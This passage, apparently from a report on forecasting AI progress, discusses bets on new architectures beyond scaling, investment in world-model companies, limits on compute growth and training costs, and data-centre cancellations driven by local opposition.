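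Several well-known researchers are betting that progress will need such a discovery. Yann LeCun said, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He has since left, and his company AMI Labs is developing systems that predict an abstract description of what happens next rather than every word or pixel. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn entirely from their own trial and error. His earlier program AlphaZero mastered chess that way, without studying human games. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs doubts that language models can form truly new concepts on their own, so he wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning.

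Investors have put over $1 billion each into AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, and $1 billion into World Labs, which builds world models, according to the publication Transformer. The total is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure each month in the third quarter of 2026. Even a small chance of another advance like the Transformer architecture could justify investments of this size.

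The evidence that current methods have a fundamental limit is mixed. A small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Another model learned to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York, but its internal map of the city included impossible routes. Unreasonable Labs reported that its system had designed an unusual material based on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and thought the result looked similar, though they weren't experts.

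The main reply to the sceptics is that scaling keeps working. Bengio and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. Reasoning models arrived during that time, so a smooth trend can be made up of several separate discoveries. Extending the trend assumes that more will come. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a smooth history to defend their assumption of steady algorithmic progress, though they don't expect that progress to stay smooth if AI research begins to accelerate.

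Smooth curves may therefore understate the value of unusual research, but that doesn't make compute less valuable. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, compares today's world models to GPT-2, which suggests that they will need a lot of scaling too. Larger language models could also help discover what replaces them. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks this is possible but doesn't expect it soon. The leading companies are hedging. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

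### Limits on building compute

In GATE, building compute quickly is expensive, but many of the other models hold compute fixed or let it grow at a set rate. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic feedback out of their calibration for simplicity and because it works more slowly than the feedback through algorithms. That omission is easier to defend in a forecast of the next year than in one that runs to 2030.

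Training compute could keep growing 5× a year until about 2030 without hitting a fundamental limit on chip production or power, according to analyses that Bengio and colleagues cite. The largest runs would then use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. But the world's total AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3× a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. At those rates, the largest training runs' share of that capacity would rise eightfold in five years.

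Compute is already scarce enough that OpenAI has turned away customers. In September 2026, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Money may run short before chips do. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps growing 3.5× a year, it will rise from about $500 million in early 2026 to $75 billion by early 2030. If final runs were still a tenth of research and development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, one company would need to spend $750 billion a year on that compute. The largest American technology companies together expected to spend a little over $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Bengio and colleagues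 warn that companies may cut back sharply if these investments don't bring in enough revenue, and that progress would then depend more on algorithms.

Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to building data centres in the United States. Heatmap, a news and data company, found that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of data centre projects after sustained opposition in the first nine months of 2026, with half of that total cancelled between July and September. Developers cancelled about half of the projects that met such opposition during the year, and projects worth roughly $1 trillion still face it. In an August poll, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. Opinion had been evenly split a year earlier.

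Other counts differ widely. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) gives $130 billion for the first quarter, including delayed projects. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. None of these figures can be subtracted directly from the $800 billion, because a cancelled project may have been years from completion and its developer may build elsewhere.

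Most research and development compute already goes to experiments, so a shortage of compute would limit research too and is not simply a reason to spend more on it. If a developer's compute fell by half across all uses, its training compute would halve, and its research effort would fall by 38% with an elasticity of 0.7. Research aimed at algorithms that work best at large scale would also lose some of its value. The loss to research would be smaller if research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, the second measure that Whitfill and Wu tried. Frontier runs would also shrink, so the developer could run as many near-frontier experiments as before.
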